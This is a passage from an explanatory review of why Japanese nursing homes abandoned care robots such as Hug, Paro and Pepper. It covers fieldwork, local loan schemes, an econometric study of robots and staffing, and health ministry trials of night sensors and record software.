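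Managers and staff at several other Japanese homes that had bought robots, as well as people from the companies that made them, told Wright similar stories of staff and residents who had largely stopped using the robots within a few months. He reports this only in a note to his article and gives no numbers, but it matters because these homes had paid for their robots and had more reason than Sakura to keep using them.

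### Wright's explanation

Wright begins by observing that the robots themselves needed care. Staff had to move, clean, start and operate them, explain them to residents again and again, watch them during use and put them away afterwards. He lists these tasks in an *MIT Technology Review* article quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* None of this work existed before the robots came, and most of it isn't measured by testing whether a machine can lift a person or lead a song.

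Wright argues that engineers treat care as a series of separate physical and verbal steps, which he calls "algorithmic care". On that view, a machine can take over one step and leave the rest unchanged. But a care worker who lifts a resident is also talking to her, noticing how she is and building trust. Hug was meant to take over lifting, Paro comforting and Pepper entertainment, tasks that all involve close contact with residents. Staff took on the work of pushing, charging and wiping the robots. Wright describes this as displacing human labour rather than replacing it. He compares it with household appliances, which removed some chores but added upkeep.

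Wright then reasons that staff who mainly fetch and supervise machines need less skill in talking to residents, and perhaps less Japanese. Japanese care workers told him that foreigners could not be fully accepted in the job because they did not know the old songs. That objection would no longer apply if a robot led the singing. Robots could therefore make it easier to hire migrants, at lower pay and with less respect for the work, although politicians had presented robots as a way to avoid relying on migrants.

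The evidence is strongest that the robots added work, because Wright saw the extra work himself. The claim that they took away parts of the job staff wanted to keep is also well supported for Hug, whose users gave the loss of contact as a reason for refusing it. It is weaker for Paro, which did not take away anything that staff clearly wanted to keep. The claim that migrants will replace staff is a forecast. Sakura did not replace anyone with migrants during the trials, and its staff and residents were less worried about foreign workers than many of the engineers were. Later statistical work on hiring, which Stanford University (2026) summarises, links robots with more care staff and with more tasks for non-regular employees.

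### One home, six weeks, and the residents' side

Sakura was a single home, and six weeks is a short time for staff to learn to use a robot. A trial that short includes all the trouble of setting up and little of the ease that comes with practice. A home that tries three robots in turn also has little reason to rewrite its care programs for any of them, and in the national trial most of the difference in results seemed to come from the care program. Wright's study is therefore better evidence of the work robots require from staff than of the most they can do for residents.

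The Gulf Today column *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026) points out that Wright did most of his fieldwork before the recent advances in AI. Better conversation could have changed his findings about Pepper, but it would not have solved the problems with Hug's width or Paro's need for charging.

The most searching criticism of Wright's book comes from Andrew Hundt, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who largely agrees with it. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024) argues that Wright describes how residents behaved but says too little about how they saw things themselves. Hundt points out that nearly everyone in a nursing home is disabled, and that staff often misjudge what disabled people need. Ito, for example, may have found Paro calming, and the robot may have given her a reason to leave the room if noise and company tired her.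 Hundt adds that some residents may be autistic without anyone knowing it, and that an intense interest which worries staff may be healthy. Taking the robot away from such a person and pressing her to socialise could deprive her of both relief and choice.

His view has some support in Wright's own material. Staff rejected Hug partly because they thought it disrespectful to residents, but Allison writes that some residents did not mind the robots and that the staff objected. The modest gains in some controlled trials of Paro also support his view. Staff who watched one resident withdraw could easily have underrated what Paro did for others.

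Hundt's account of Ito is conjecture, and he acknowledges that his suggestions may not fit any particular resident in the book. He also does not conclude that homes should buy Paro. He lists its cost, extra work, stigma and the risk of infection as barriers, and wants researchers to compare robots with non-robotic alternatives.

More importantly, Hundt and the director of Sakura were answering different questions. The director was judging whether Paro saved labour, and it could have comforted Ito while still taking up staff time. The sensing robot in the national trial had raised the same conflict. If residents' comfort had been the main test at Sakura, the home might have kept Paro and returned the other two. That would be a good reason to ask residents more often, but it does not weaken Wright's explanation of why homes give up robots.

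### Four homes in 2019

For *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan* (2021), Gabriele Vogt and Anne-Sophie König visited four other homes in January and February 2019, two around Tokyo and two in the Kansai region, which includes Osaka and Kyoto. They spent about half a day in each and interviewed its managers for around two hours. They chose homes that seemed ordinary, although they found them through personal introductions. Their visits were too short to show what Wright saw over seven months, and they heard mostly from managers, but they could compare several homes and a wider range of devices.

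A home in Yokohama bought robotic exoskeletons, which care workers wear to support the lower back. Even trained staff needed at least half an hour and a colleague's help to put one on. That was too slow for emergencies and for planned work, so the home stopped using them.

The same home had put Pepper at its reception desk to register visitors. Families disliked it so much that the managers removed it, and when Vogt and König visited, it was standing around the corner under a grey blanket. The families' objection had nothing to do with the workload of care staff. The managers were still fairly enthusiastic about technology, and their staff made good use of hands-free wireless headsets, which were inexpensive and quick to learn.

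The director of a nursing home in Kyoto bought a bed that splits in two, with one half turning into a wheelchair, so that nobody has to lift the resident across. Its surface was slippery, so residents could slide down as the bed changed shape. A care worker had to hold them in position, which was also hard physical work. Staff put a blanket over the surface to stop the sliding, but the blanket could get caught in the mechanism.

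She had also bought robots to clean the floors, but the staff, unlike those at Sakura, were reluctant to use them. The director blamed their age and expected younger workers to be more open. Vogt and König thought that residents might trip over the machines and that they did not clean as well as a person. So Wright's rule that staff will accept a robot that takes over an unpopular chore does not always hold. The robot also has to do the chore well enough, and safely, around residents who walk unsteadily.

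A home in Nara avoided most of these problems by buying very little. One staff member followed new products and asked other homes about their experience with them before the managers discussed a purchase. Instead of a bathing machine, the home installed short, deep, traditional Japanese tubs, which residents could more easily use by themselves.

Large companies could be more systematic. Benesse, which runs many care homes, tests devices in the homes that are interested in them. When it introduced electronic care records, staff were sceptical, so it trained a group from each home to teach their colleagues, and use increased over time. Migrant workers found it easier to type Japanese than to write it by hand, and their Japanese colleagues no longer had to correct their notes. This gives some support to Wright's idea that technology can make it easier to employ migrants. However, the software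 replaced handwriting and did not change contact with residents.

Vogt and König also cite a 2018 survey that is more favorable to robots. The recruitment service Helpman Japan found that 52.3% of care workers were satisfied with their jobs where their employer had introduced robotic devices or software, compared with 45.6% elsewhere. This doesn't prove that the technology caused the difference, since an employer with money for equipment may also treat its staff better in other ways. It does suggest that staff at most workplaces with the technology are not unhappy about it.

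### Free loans in Okayama

Okayama, a city in western Japan, has lent robots to care providers for three months at a time, free of charge, and asked their staff what they thought. In fiscal 2021, 49 providers borrowed 158 devices of six kinds. Okayama City's report on the loans (2022) contains answers from 308 staff, ratings of 175 residents, and many pages of comments.

The loans had begun two years earlier with seven devices, but one maker had since withdrawn. The answers staff gave about each of the remaining six after three months are below. The other staff were undecided or did not reply.

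| Device | Staff asked | Would like to go on using it | Would rather not |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALRO, a small talking humanoid | 72 | 45.8% | 25.0% |
| Paro | 187 | 41.8% | 26.2% |
| Bed sensor | 61 | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Wristband that tracks pulse and activity | 41 | 26.8% | 9.8% |
| Power-assist glove for hand exercises | 30 | 16.6% | 10.0% |
| HAL, a wearable aid for lifting | 44 | 6.8% | 56.8% |

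Staff comments explain why HAL came last. They said it took time to put on, got in the way if they kept it on, and pushed them upright when they wanted to stay bent over. Staff in Yokohama gave much the same reasons for not using the exoskeletons there.

Okayama's staff reported slight relief on average. On a scale from −3 to +3, mental burden improved by 0.42, physical burden by 0.24 and the atmosphere at work by 0.53. Wright found that robots made more work, but the two findings may not conflict, because Okayama's staff rated how they felt and did not time their tasks. The providers had also volunteered for the scheme, and a new robot that amuses residents can make a shift feel easier even if it saves no time.

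Some staff did say the robots saved labor. One provider said it could look after restless residents with dementia with one care worker for every four residents instead of one for every two. Another had a resident who became lonely whenever nobody was beside her, but could be left alone once she had Paro. These are isolated reports from people who were trying to make the scheme work, but they show that a robot can sometimes replace company that staff could not easily provide.

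More often staff described the chores on Wright's list. In one place the night shift had to wipe and charge Paro every day. In others someone had to watch residents while they held it, in case they dropped the expensive machine, tried to feed it or walked off with it. Several people wrote that they were afraid of breaking it. Staff also had to clean it between users, a particular worry during the pandemic. They often had to step in when PALRO misheard people, and its battery ran down quickly.

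Residents' reactions varied even more than at Sakura. Many smiled, sang, or spoke to Paro, even though they seldom spoke to anyone, and staff learned about residents' pasts from how they treated it. Some quarrelled over it because each believed it was hers. One heard a baby crying and said she had to look for the child. Others found it frightening, childish, or too heavy. One resident doted on it at first but after a month was shouting at it to be quiet, and many lost interest.

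One care worker thought that residents who had grown fond of a robot would feel a sense of loss when it was taken away at the end of the loan. Homes seldom have to consider this when they stop using a lifting machine.

Okayama tried to ask residents directly, as Hundt recommends. For residents able to answer, it used a questionnaire about how the devices had affected their feelings, and 21 of the 175 replied. They reported the largest gain in their sense of security, averaging about 1 point on a scale from −3 to +3. The answers cover all the devices together and come from the residents best able to speak for themselves. In a home like Sakura, watching what residents choose to do may be more informative than a questionnaire.

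Okayama also found that staff had revised the care plan beforehand for only 4.6% of the residents. Most providers had added the robot without otherwise changing the daily routine, as had the least successful organisations in the national trial. The city recommended that providers revise at least their own support plan before a device arrives, so that staff agree on its purpose.

Several providers said they would not use the devices at full price and asked for subsidies or cheap monthly rental. One small provider regretted applying because of the paperwork.

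### Paro at home

Okayama runs a separate scheme for people who live in their own homes. Since January 2014, it has rented out devices that the national insurance does not cover, and users pay about a tenth of the rent. Paro initially cost users 3,000 yen a month before tax, according to the city's 2014 presentation to the health ministry, so the full rent was roughly 30,000 yen. The city still offered Paro in fiscal 2023, according to its report for that year.

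Loans rose from 134 in fiscal 2014 to 753 in 2019 and 942 in 2022, according to a 2024 summary by the city of Kitakyushu, which was considering its own scheme. These totals cover all devices and may count the same person more than once, so they do not show how many people kept Paro or for how long.

Even so, a private home is in some ways an easier place for a companion robot than a nursing home. The older person does not have to share it, it does not need disinfecting between users, and relatives who pay monthly can return it when the older person tires of it. One provider in the other scheme also wrote that Paro did not suit groups and would probably do more good one-to-one in someone's own house. There, a relative or the older person charges and cleans the robot, and no manager counts the time this takes.

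### A robot that staff welcomed

The clearest exception to Wright's account is an Irish company's wheeled robot that filters air and kills microbes with ultraviolet light. In 2022 it spent eight weeks in a care home in Dublin and then eight in one in Tokyo. Kodate, Kohli and colleagues (2024), in *Assembling Sociality in Caring Spaces*, observed its use and interviewed seven staff in each home.

It made the kind of extra work that Wright described. It did not move on its own, so staff had to push it or steer it by remote control. They also had to fetch it from another unit and find somewhere to charge it. Yet they liked it, and staff in Tokyo named it Kato-chan and gave it a face, hair, hands and an apron. They played music when it moved, partly to warn residents that it was coming. Older people waved at it and talked to it.

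The likely reason is that it let singing resume. The Tokyo home had stopped karaoke in its day service because of Covid-19, and it decided that singing could start again while the purifier was running. Unlike Hug, which had taken an occasion for talk away from staff, this robot gave one back. Wright's explanation therefore needs a small change. Staff will put up with a machine that needs looking after if it gives them more or better time with residents, and the number of chores it adds matters less to them.

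Infection rules prevented the researchers from observing residents regularly. The conditions were also unusually good. An engineer spent a week in the Tokyo home training staff, and engineering students were on call in case the robot failed. The staff also knew they would have the robot for only eight weeks. It is unclear whether they would have kept charging it once karaoke no longer depended on it.

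Giulia De Togni of the University of Edinburgh, who has been studying care robots in Japan, writes in Asia Times (2026) that in many of the tests she watched, engineers had cleared the floor and stood by to help. In some, they controlled the robot partly or entirely from a distance. Machines still struggled in real care homes, which were crowded and unpredictable. The family carers and care workers she spoke to had mixed feelings about the robots, as carers did during Wright's fieldwork.

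She expects devices for lifting, mobility and routine monitoring to be the most widely accepted, and some of the people she interviewed welcomed help with lifting. But staff at Sakura resisted robots most for lifting. People may like the idea of a lifting machine more than they like fetching one eight times a day for each resident.

### Recurring causes of abandonment

The same causes come up in several of these studies:

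- The robot creates more work than it saves, because staff have to move, charge, clean and watch it. Wright saw this with all three robots at Sakura, and Okayama's staff described it with Paro and PALRO.
- Preparing the device takes longer than the task itself. Vogt and König found this with exoskeletons in Yokohama, and staff in Okayama said the same of HAL.
- The machine takes over contact that staff value, as with Hug in Wright's conversation with Danely.
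- It does not fit the building or people's bodies. Hundt describes how Hug blocked corridors, and Vogt and König how residents slid down the bed in Kyoto.
- Residents get bored, frightened or possessive, which staff reported in Okayama, or visitors object, as they did to Pepper in Vogt and König's Yokohama home.
- The home cannot justify the cost when it needs as many staff as before. Marshall gives this as management's reason at Sakura, and providers in Okayama doubted that they would pay once the free loan ended.

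## The effect of robots on staffing in nursing homes

Wright saw how much work robots created in one nursing home, but he could not tell whether homes with robots generally end up with more or fewer staff. The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka used a national survey to investigate. Their working paper appeared in January 2021, and Eggleston and colleagues, including Ellie Xi, published an updated version with the same staffing estimates in August 2026. They concluded that robots led nursing homes to employ more care workers and nurses, all of the increase on flexible contracts, and made it easier to retain them. This finding is hard to reconcile with the experience of homes that returned their robots because they saved too little time.

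### The homes and their devices

The Care Work Foundation surveys a random sample of care providers each year, and about half reply. The economists used the 2017 answers from 857 nursing homes. In about four-fifths of them, residents usually stay for the rest of their lives. The others are rehabilitation facilities, where people stay for three to six months. The share of nursing homes with any robot rose from 17.6% in 2016 to 26% (223 homes) in 2017.

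Monitoring sensors were the most common device, used in 128 homes. Sixty-six homes had a transfer aid, 45 had a device for walking, toileting or bathing, and 24 had a communication robot. Some had more than one type. The economists' findings on the effect of robots are therefore mostly about monitoring sensors.

### Why a plain comparison misleads

Homes with robots averaged 47.7 care workers, compared with 40.4 in homes without them. But the homes with robots were also larger, owned more lifts and other equipment, and were more likely to have a personnel manager (68% against 58%) and to have raised wages to keep staff (59% against 45%). A well-run home may both buy robots and recruit well, so a simple comparison could attribute the effects of good management to the robots.

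The error can also go the other way, because a home that cannot find staff may buy robots, which then appear to have reduced its workforce. When Eggleston and colleagues adjusted for everything they could measure, including the number and frailty of residents, homes with robots had about 4% more care workers and 7% more nurses, though only the figure for nurses was statistically significant. Differences that the survey did not measure could still bias these estimates.

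### Subsidies as a natural experiment

The economists needed a factor that led some homes to buy robots but was unrelated to how well they were run or how easily they could hire, so they used purchase subsidies. In 2017 some prefectures planned to subsidise many robots and others none, so a home's chance of getting help depended partly on its location. Noa Ronkin calls this a "geographic nudge" in Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage*. The economists' measure, known as an instrumental variable, was the number of robots a prefecture planned to subsidise divided by its number of nursing homes. It ranged from 0 to 1.16 and averaged 0.21.

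The method uses two equations:

- robot = π × planned subsidies + controls + unmeasured influences
- log(staff) = β × robot + controls + unmeasured influences

β is the effect of having a robot on log staff. Estimating it from the staff equation alone fails if unmeasured influences on staffing also affect which homes buy robots. If planned subsidies are unrelated to those influences, however, β equals the difference in log staff associated with one more planned robot per home, divided by π, the resulting increase in the chance of having a robot. The economists estimated π at 0.43, or 43 percentage points.

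Nursing homes in a prefecture that planned the average number of subsidies, 0.21 per home, were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a robot than homes in a prefecture that planned none. The published estimates imply that they also had about 2.5% more care workers, or one extra person in a home with 42. If robots are the only reason for the extra staff, the whole difference must come from the nine homes in a hundred that bought a robot because of the subsidy, and those homes must have increased their care workers by about 28% on average.

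For that reasoning to work, four things have to be true:

- Planned subsidies changed how many homes had robots.
- Once the controls are in place, the planned number was unrelated to anything else that affects staffing.
- Subsidies affected staffing only through robots.
- No home went without a robot because its prefecture was more generous.

Of the four conditions, only the link between subsidies and purchases can be checked directly, and it was strong. A more generous subsidy is unlikely to have discouraged any home from buying robots. The other two conditions are less secure. Even if all four hold, the estimate applies only to homes that bought robots because of the subsidy, not to those that would have bought them anyway or would never have bought them.

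### The estimates

The table shows the adjusted comparison beside the estimates that use subsidies. The figures for pay and the wage share come from the 2021 version. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Adjusted comparison | Using subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| All care workers | +4% | +32%* |
| All nurses | +7%* | +47%* |
| All employees | +6% | +29%* |
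| Care workers on regular contracts | +3% | −8% |
| Care workers on flexible contracts | +8% | +189%* |
| Nurses on flexible contracts | +4% | +119%* |
| Manager calls keeping staff a problem | −2 points | −26 points* |
| Monthly pay of regular nurses | −1% | −20%* |
| Monthly pay of regular care workers | −1% | −3% |
| Wages as a share of revenue | +0.6 points | −7.7 points* |
| Growth in revenue | −1.1 points | −4.4 points |

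Some of these percentages are higher than the ones in the press because the economists estimated effects in logarithms and read them directly as percentages. They reported 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses and 26% more employees. This shortcut is accurate for small effects but too low for large ones. With it, the number of care workers on flexible contracts roughly doubles from an average of about 12, but with the exact conversion it nearly triples.

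It is hard to believe that buying a few bed sensors would cause even a doubling. The economists argue that the estimate jumped from 4% to 28% because homes with hiring trouble were more likely to buy robots, which hid the true effect in the plain comparison. That is possible, but homes with robots were slightly less likely to call keeping staff a problem, and they lost a slightly smaller share of their care workers each year (14.3% against 15.6%). Neither difference was significant, and the robots may already have helped by the time of the survey. Still, nothing in the survey suggests that the buyers had unusual trouble with staffing.

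Robots also had a large estimated effect on managers' reports of retention problems. About a third of all managers called keeping staff a problem, and robots reduced that share by an estimated 26 percentage points, with a margin of error from 2 to 50. But the estimated fall in the share of care workers who actually left was 4 points, with a margin of error far too wide to rule out no effect or a rise.

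Eggleston and colleagues suggested that nurses' pay fell by a fifth because sensors reduced night rounds and night shifts, or because more nurses had begun to work part-time. The survey did not record hours, so they could not check. Fewer night shifts probably cannot explain so large a drop, because the average home for permanent residents had only four regular nurses, who could hardly have covered every night. The economists thought care workers avoided a drop because their pay was already near the legal minimum. That was true of hourly care workers, but regular ones averaged about 281,000 yen a month, which would take 311 hours to earn at the minimum wage. In the 2026 version of the paper, the wage estimates appear only in the appendix.

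### Where the instrument could fail

The most serious doubt concerns how prefectures arrived at the planned number of robots. Municipalities asked nursing homes about their plans to adopt robots, and the prefecture added up the municipal plans and sent them to the central government. Eggleston and colleagues argue that this process supports their method, because robots were a small item in a lump-sum budget, but it could equally undermine the method. A prefecture with many ambitious managers would report more plans and receive more subsidies, and those managers would probably also be better at recruiting. Some of the apparent effect of robots would then be due to the managers.

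The same regional fund also paid for recruiting care workers and improving buildings. The economists controlled for both, which helps if the recorded sums reflect how prefectures spent the money.

They also tested whether prefectures that subsidised robots differed from the rest in population, wages, job vacancies and about 17 other characteristics. No difference was significant at the 5% level, but with only 47 prefectures and so many characteristics, the test could detect only very large differences. The main analysis has a similar problem. It covers 857 homes, but the subsidies vary only between prefectures and the full model controls for 17 prefecture characteristics, so there are far fewer than 857 independent comparisons.

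The method also magnifies errors. In the example above, it divides a difference in staffing by 0.09. If homes in the subsidising prefecture had 1% more care workers for some unrelated reason, the estimated effect would be 11 percentage points too high.

The appendix to the 2026 working paper shows how much the result depends on the controls. The figures below are estimated effects on the number of care workers in log points, where 0.28 means about 32% more workers. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

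| Controls included | All care workers | Regular contracts | Flexible contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.47 | −0.52 | −0.21 |
| Prefecture characteristics | −0.11 | −0.29 | 0.57* |
| Also location and type of home | −0.05 | −0.49* | 0.94* |
| Also number of residents at each care level | 0.28* | −0.19 | 1.42* |
| Also equipment, management and local labour shortage | 0.28* | −0.08 | 1.06* |

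The overall increase appears only when the economists adjust for residents. The adjustment makes sense because a home with more and frailer residents needs more staff. It would mislead if robots changed which residents a home took in, but in a later survey of 805 homes the economists found no significant change in residents' care levels in the year after adoption. The increase in flexible contracts is more dependable because it appears in a much earlier row and remains in every later one. In two of the rows, regular jobs fall by a third or more.

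Other checks supported the economists' findings. Using the subsidies planned for 2016 gave similar results, and so did leaving out the rehabilitation facilities. For five prefectures, including Okayama, they had to estimate the planned number from other budget figures, and dropping these prefectures made the effect larger. Controlling for a home's other services, such as day care at the same address, reduced the estimate for care workers only slightly. The economists could not repeat the analysis for 2018 because by then so many prefectures offered subsidies that the differences between them had nearly disappeared.

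The published paper is more cautious than some of the publicity. Ronkin writes that the researchers "could confidently isolate" the effect of the technology, but Eggleston and colleagues write that their method suggests causal effects and that others should test it further.

### Care quality

The 2017 survey contained almost nothing on the quality of care. The evidence on that comes from surveys of nursing homes that Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston carried out in 2020 and 2022 for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024; published in *Labour Economics* in January 2025). Homes with robots restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers, the sores that people get from lying too long in one position. These homes also employed and kept more staff, especially care workers on flexible contracts, and the link was strongest for monitoring sensors.

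Sensors could plausibly reduce the use of restraints, because staff who get an alert when a confused resident starts to climb out of bed have less reason to tie her in or put up rails. But a well-run home may both restrain people less and buy sensors, and this study did not use the subsidies to separate these two explanations. Eggleston and colleagues describe its results as correlations.

Homes with mobility robots, which help residents move about, had more falls. Lee and colleagues suggest that frail residents got into difficulty when they tried to move more with unfamiliar devices. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), a commentary by an American technology think tank, reports a 2% rise in productivity and revenue, but the 2017 data had shown no significant change in revenue. Most nursing homes were nearly full and charged fixed prices,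 so they had little room to earn more.

### What the estimates say about talking robots

Only 24 of the 857 homes had a communication robot, and three of those also had a monitoring sensor. In their analysis by type, the economists grouped communication robots with sensors, which outnumbered them five to one, and gave no separate estimate for communication robots.

The study's method could not have produced a reliable estimate for each type of robot. It used a single instrumental variable, the planned number of subsidised robots, which raised purchases of sensors, lifts and other devices at the same time. Estimating the effect of each type separately in effect attributed the whole difference in staffing to that type, so rarer devices appeared to have larger effects. Taken literally, the estimate for mobility robots means that a home with one employs 217 times as many flexible care workers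 as it otherwise would.

The benefits staff get from monitoring sensors also do not carry over easily to talking robots. In a government survey that the economists cite, 42% of workers who had used the sensors said they reduced the mental strain of the job, and 32% said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. A sensor can save staff a visit whether or not the resident understands or likes it, but a talking robot does nothing for her unless she responds to it. The economists also cite a pilot study by Obayashi and Masuyama in which communication robots lightened night work, but that system combined the robots with monitoring sensors.

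### How more staff and more work can both be true

Three explanations could reconcile these results with the fieldwork, in which robots added to the staff's work. The evidence best supports the simplest one, that the two kinds of research covered different devices.

Wright's home tried a free-standing lifting machine, Paro and Pepper. In the 2017 survey, 28 homes had a free-standing lift and 24 had a communication robot, which means few homes with robots had the kinds he saw. By contrast, staff do not have to fetch a bed sensor before each use or sit with the resident while it works. The economists describe a government pilot in 40 nursing homes that found a similar contrast. Managers said that with sensors one worker could do what had taken several, although the time needed did not fall, while care workers said that free-standing lifts took time to use. In the later surveys by Lee and colleagues,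 the link with staffing was also strongest for sensors.

Homes that kept their robots also probably differed from homes that gave them up. Wright's home returned its robots after the trial, so a survey would have counted it among the homes without any. The Care Work Foundation's data cannot be used to follow a home from one year to the next, so nobody can count how many had tried a robot and dropped it. The homes that had robots in 2017 were bigger and better equipped. Wright's home was also more thinly staffed than the average home in the survey, even allowing for the survey's inclusion of people who work in other services at the same site, so its staff probably had less time to spare for a machine that needed looking after.

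These differences may account for much of the small gap in the plain comparison. If they accounted for all of it, the estimate based on subsidies should have been smaller, but it was about seven times as large. Given the doubts about how prefectures planned their subsidies, this is only weak evidence that robots themselves affected staffing.

The remaining possibility is that homes with robots hired more people to look after the robots. The tasks Wright listed, such as fetching, charging and wiping down the robots, would suit part-time staff. Engineers Ireland's *Using robots in nursing homes brings about higher staff retention*, an account of the later surveys, reports that robots were associated with higher demand for part-time and less experienced staff and lower demand for experienced staff. This also fits Wright's fear that robots would make care work less skilled.

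However, homes with robots do not appear to have spent more on wages, as they would have if robots had required more labour overall. The economists estimated that wages fell as a share of revenue, while revenue did not change significantly. A home can employ a quarter more people on a smaller wage bill only if the average employee works fewer hours or earns less. Homes most likely replaced some full-time posts with a larger number of part-time ones, and Eggleston and colleagues accept that the total amount of labour may not have changed. At the lower end of the margin of error, a home with robots had about eight fewer regular care workers and at least twelve more on flexible contracts, which could easily add up to the same hours.

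If the subsidy method is unsound, neither the wage figures nor the large rise in staff is reliable, so there is no large rise to explain. The only remaining finding is the 4% difference in care workers, which could be due to chance.

There is little evidence for or against Wright's forecast that robots would make it easier to hire migrants. In 2017, 21% of homes with robots employed foreign workers, compared with 14% of homes without them, but the estimated effect from the subsidy method was close to zero, with a margin of error of ±26 percentage points.

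Managers may also see robots differently from the people who use them. In January 2020 the economists asked more than 700 nursing home managers about robots, and 86% agreed that wearable lifting aids reduce workers' physical burden. In Okayama, few of the staff who had tried such a device wanted to keep using it. Both groups can be right, since an aid may reduce strain on the back but take too long to put on. Neither the managers' answers nor the head counts show how staff spend their time. To measure that, researchers have to follow staff through a shift and time their work, as the health ministry later did in its trials of sensors.

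## The turn from robots to sensors and software, 2018–2026

Between 2018 and 2026 the health ministry shifted its support from machines that lift residents or talk to them towards three tools for staff: monitoring sensors, record software and headsets that let care workers speak to each other across a building. The ministry still helps pay for lifting machines and talking robots, but its fee supplements for care technology reward the use of the three tools. Its grants also focus on them because, according to its June 2026 briefing, trials have confirmed that they save working time. Staff in those trials recorded how they spent their shifts, information that the 2017 survey of nursing homes could not provide.

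### Sensors enter the fee rules

The ministry's first fee rules to include sensors covered night staffing. A nursing home earns a higher fee if it has one more night worker than the legal minimum. From 2018, a home with sensors for at least 15% of its residents could earn the fee with 0.9 of an extra worker, counted in hours. In 2021 the ministry lowered the threshold to 10% and added a tier that required only 0.6 of an extra worker if every resident had a sensor and staff carried headsets or similar equipment. Homes that met such conditions could also run with fewer night staff than the ordinary minimum.

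The committee that advises on care fees asked for proof that this was safe. Its chairman, Tanaka, collected the members' comments in *第211回社会保障審議会介護給付費分科会（持ち回り開催）の概要について* (2022). One member, Ishida, wanted the ministry to look for harm as well as benefit, and to check whether the sensors had created new problems for staff.

In June 2022 the cabinet's regulatory reform plan required the health ministry to run trials in private care residences and decide by March 2024 whether advanced homes could work with fewer staff, according to a paper on the Cabinet Office's website. The ministry designed its fiscal 2022 trials to supply evidence for the next fee revision. They covered night sensors, other devices, and care assistants who take over simple tasks such as tidying.

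Grants had already moved in the same direction. From fiscal 2019 to fiscal 2022, the ministry's tally for its robot grants rose from 1,813 to 2,930, while its tally for software and other information technology rose from 195 to 5,075.

### Where the saved minutes came from

The health ministry published a detailed account of one of these trials in March 2022. Fifty-nine facilities tested bed sensors or cameras at night, and 27 of them also used headsets. Some had no sensors before the trial, but more than half already had some and added more. Staff recorded what they did between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. on five nights before the change and on five nights in each of two later periods. The ministry added up the minutes each worker spent on direct care and on rounds. The figures below are averages for the 47 facilities in its main analysis.

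| Task | Minutes before | Minutes about seven weeks later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toileting | 120.8 | 110.2 | −10.6 |
| Moving residents and turning them in bed | 45.9 | 41.0 | −4.9 |
| Help with daily activities, and conversation | 27.4 | 21.7 | −5.7 |
| Responding to wandering and similar behaviour | 12.3 | 11.1 | −1.2 |
| Other direct care | 14.2 | 15.7 | +1.5 |
| Rounds and walking | 45.6 | 40.1 | −5.5 |
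| Total | 266.3 | 239.8 | −26.5 |

The total fell by a tenth, a statistically significant drop. Only a fifth of the reduction came from rounds, and the rest came from staff spending less time with residents.

The fall in direct care time is awkward for the ministry, which wants homes to spend the time they save on direct care. The ministry attributes the fall to sensors that tell staff when a resident wakes and may need the toilet, so they arrive in time and change fewer wet sheets. A night worker who no longer wakes sleeping people to check on them also spends less time on direct care, and the residents are better off. But direct care time would also fall if residents got less attention, and the minutes alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

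The trial's design favoured the sensors. The ministry invited 532 facilities by email and 102 replied, so those that took part were interested in the devices. If it ran short of facilities, the ministry planned to ask the manufacturers to suggest some. The project paid for the equipment and removed it afterwards. The trial had no comparison group, and staff timed their own work knowing what was being tested.

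### Seventeen minutes

The ministry now uses a smaller figure. Its 2026 briefing cites a November 2023 health ministry paper in which night staff with sensors spent an average of 17 minutes less per shift on direct care and rounds across 38 facilities. That is about 3% of a ten-hour night. In a home with four night workers, the time saved adds up to 68 minutes, but it is spread over four people and many interruptions, so the home could not run the shift with one fewer worker.

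Time savings also varied widely around the average. The health ministry ran further trials for its March 2025 report, *介護ロボット等による生産性向上の取組に関する効果測定事業 報告書*, and pooled results from 152 facilities from fiscal 2020 to 2024. In 30.3% of them, direct care and rounds took as long as before or longer. Another 27.6% saved up to 10% of that time, and 17.1% saved more than 30%.

Homes that installed more sensors did not save more time. Of the 39 homes that added sensors for up to a tenth of their beds, about a quarter saved no time, compared with 43% of the 30 homes that added them for more than 30% of beds. These groups are small, and a large installation may take longer to get used to. Still, if the sensors saved the time, homes with more of them should have saved more. The results probably depend more on how each home reorganised its night work, as they did with the sensing robot in the 2016 trial.

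There is less evidence for the other two favoured tools. With record software, each worker spent about six minutes less per shift on records, documents and coordination, but this figure comes from only nine facilities. For headsets, the ministry's briefing gives no figure in minutes and says only that staff can share information with everyone at once.

Some of the machines that the ministry no longer favours also did well on this kind of measurement. A lifting machine allowed one worker instead of two to take a resident to the toilet, and cut the time spent moving the resident by nine minutes per visit. A sensor that predicts when someone needs the toilet saved about three minutes per worker per shift. Time savings alone therefore don't explain why the ministry chose sensors and software. A more likely reason is that they work for the whole shift without anyone having to fetch them. Having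 to fetch the lifting machine was the main complaint about it in Wright's nursing home.

### Smaller effects in Kanagawa and Owariasahi

Kanagawa's 2024 testing programme, which also covered communication robots, offers a check on the ministry's numbers. Analysts at Kanagawa University of Human Services compared how each worker spent their time before and after sensors were introduced. Time on direct care fell by 4.4 minutes and time on indirect work by 9.2, both statistically significant. When they compared whole facilities instead, the reductions were 3.4 and 4.9 minutes, and neither was significant.

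The total saving of 13.6 minutes is close to the ministry's 17, but two-thirds of it came from indirect work. It may also cover more than one shift, because the average times for work and breaks add up to about 30 hours per worker and the analysts did not state the period covered. If their estimates cover the same 30 hours, the saving is below 1%.

Staff scored 0.9 points lower on a stress questionnaire that runs from 0 to 54, a small but statistically significant improvement. They seemed to make fewer routine rounds and more visits to residents who were getting up or needed the toilet, though none of these changes was statistically significant. That pattern would fit the purpose of the sensors, which is to replace scheduled visits with visits when needed.

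Headsets had no significant effect on steps, distance or stress in Kanagawa. Of 83 staff who had used them, 33 found it easier to ask a colleague for help and 37 found it easier to consult one. Most of the others noticed no difference. Headsets are cheap and staff like them, which may be reason enough to buy them, but these results are weak evidence that they save time.

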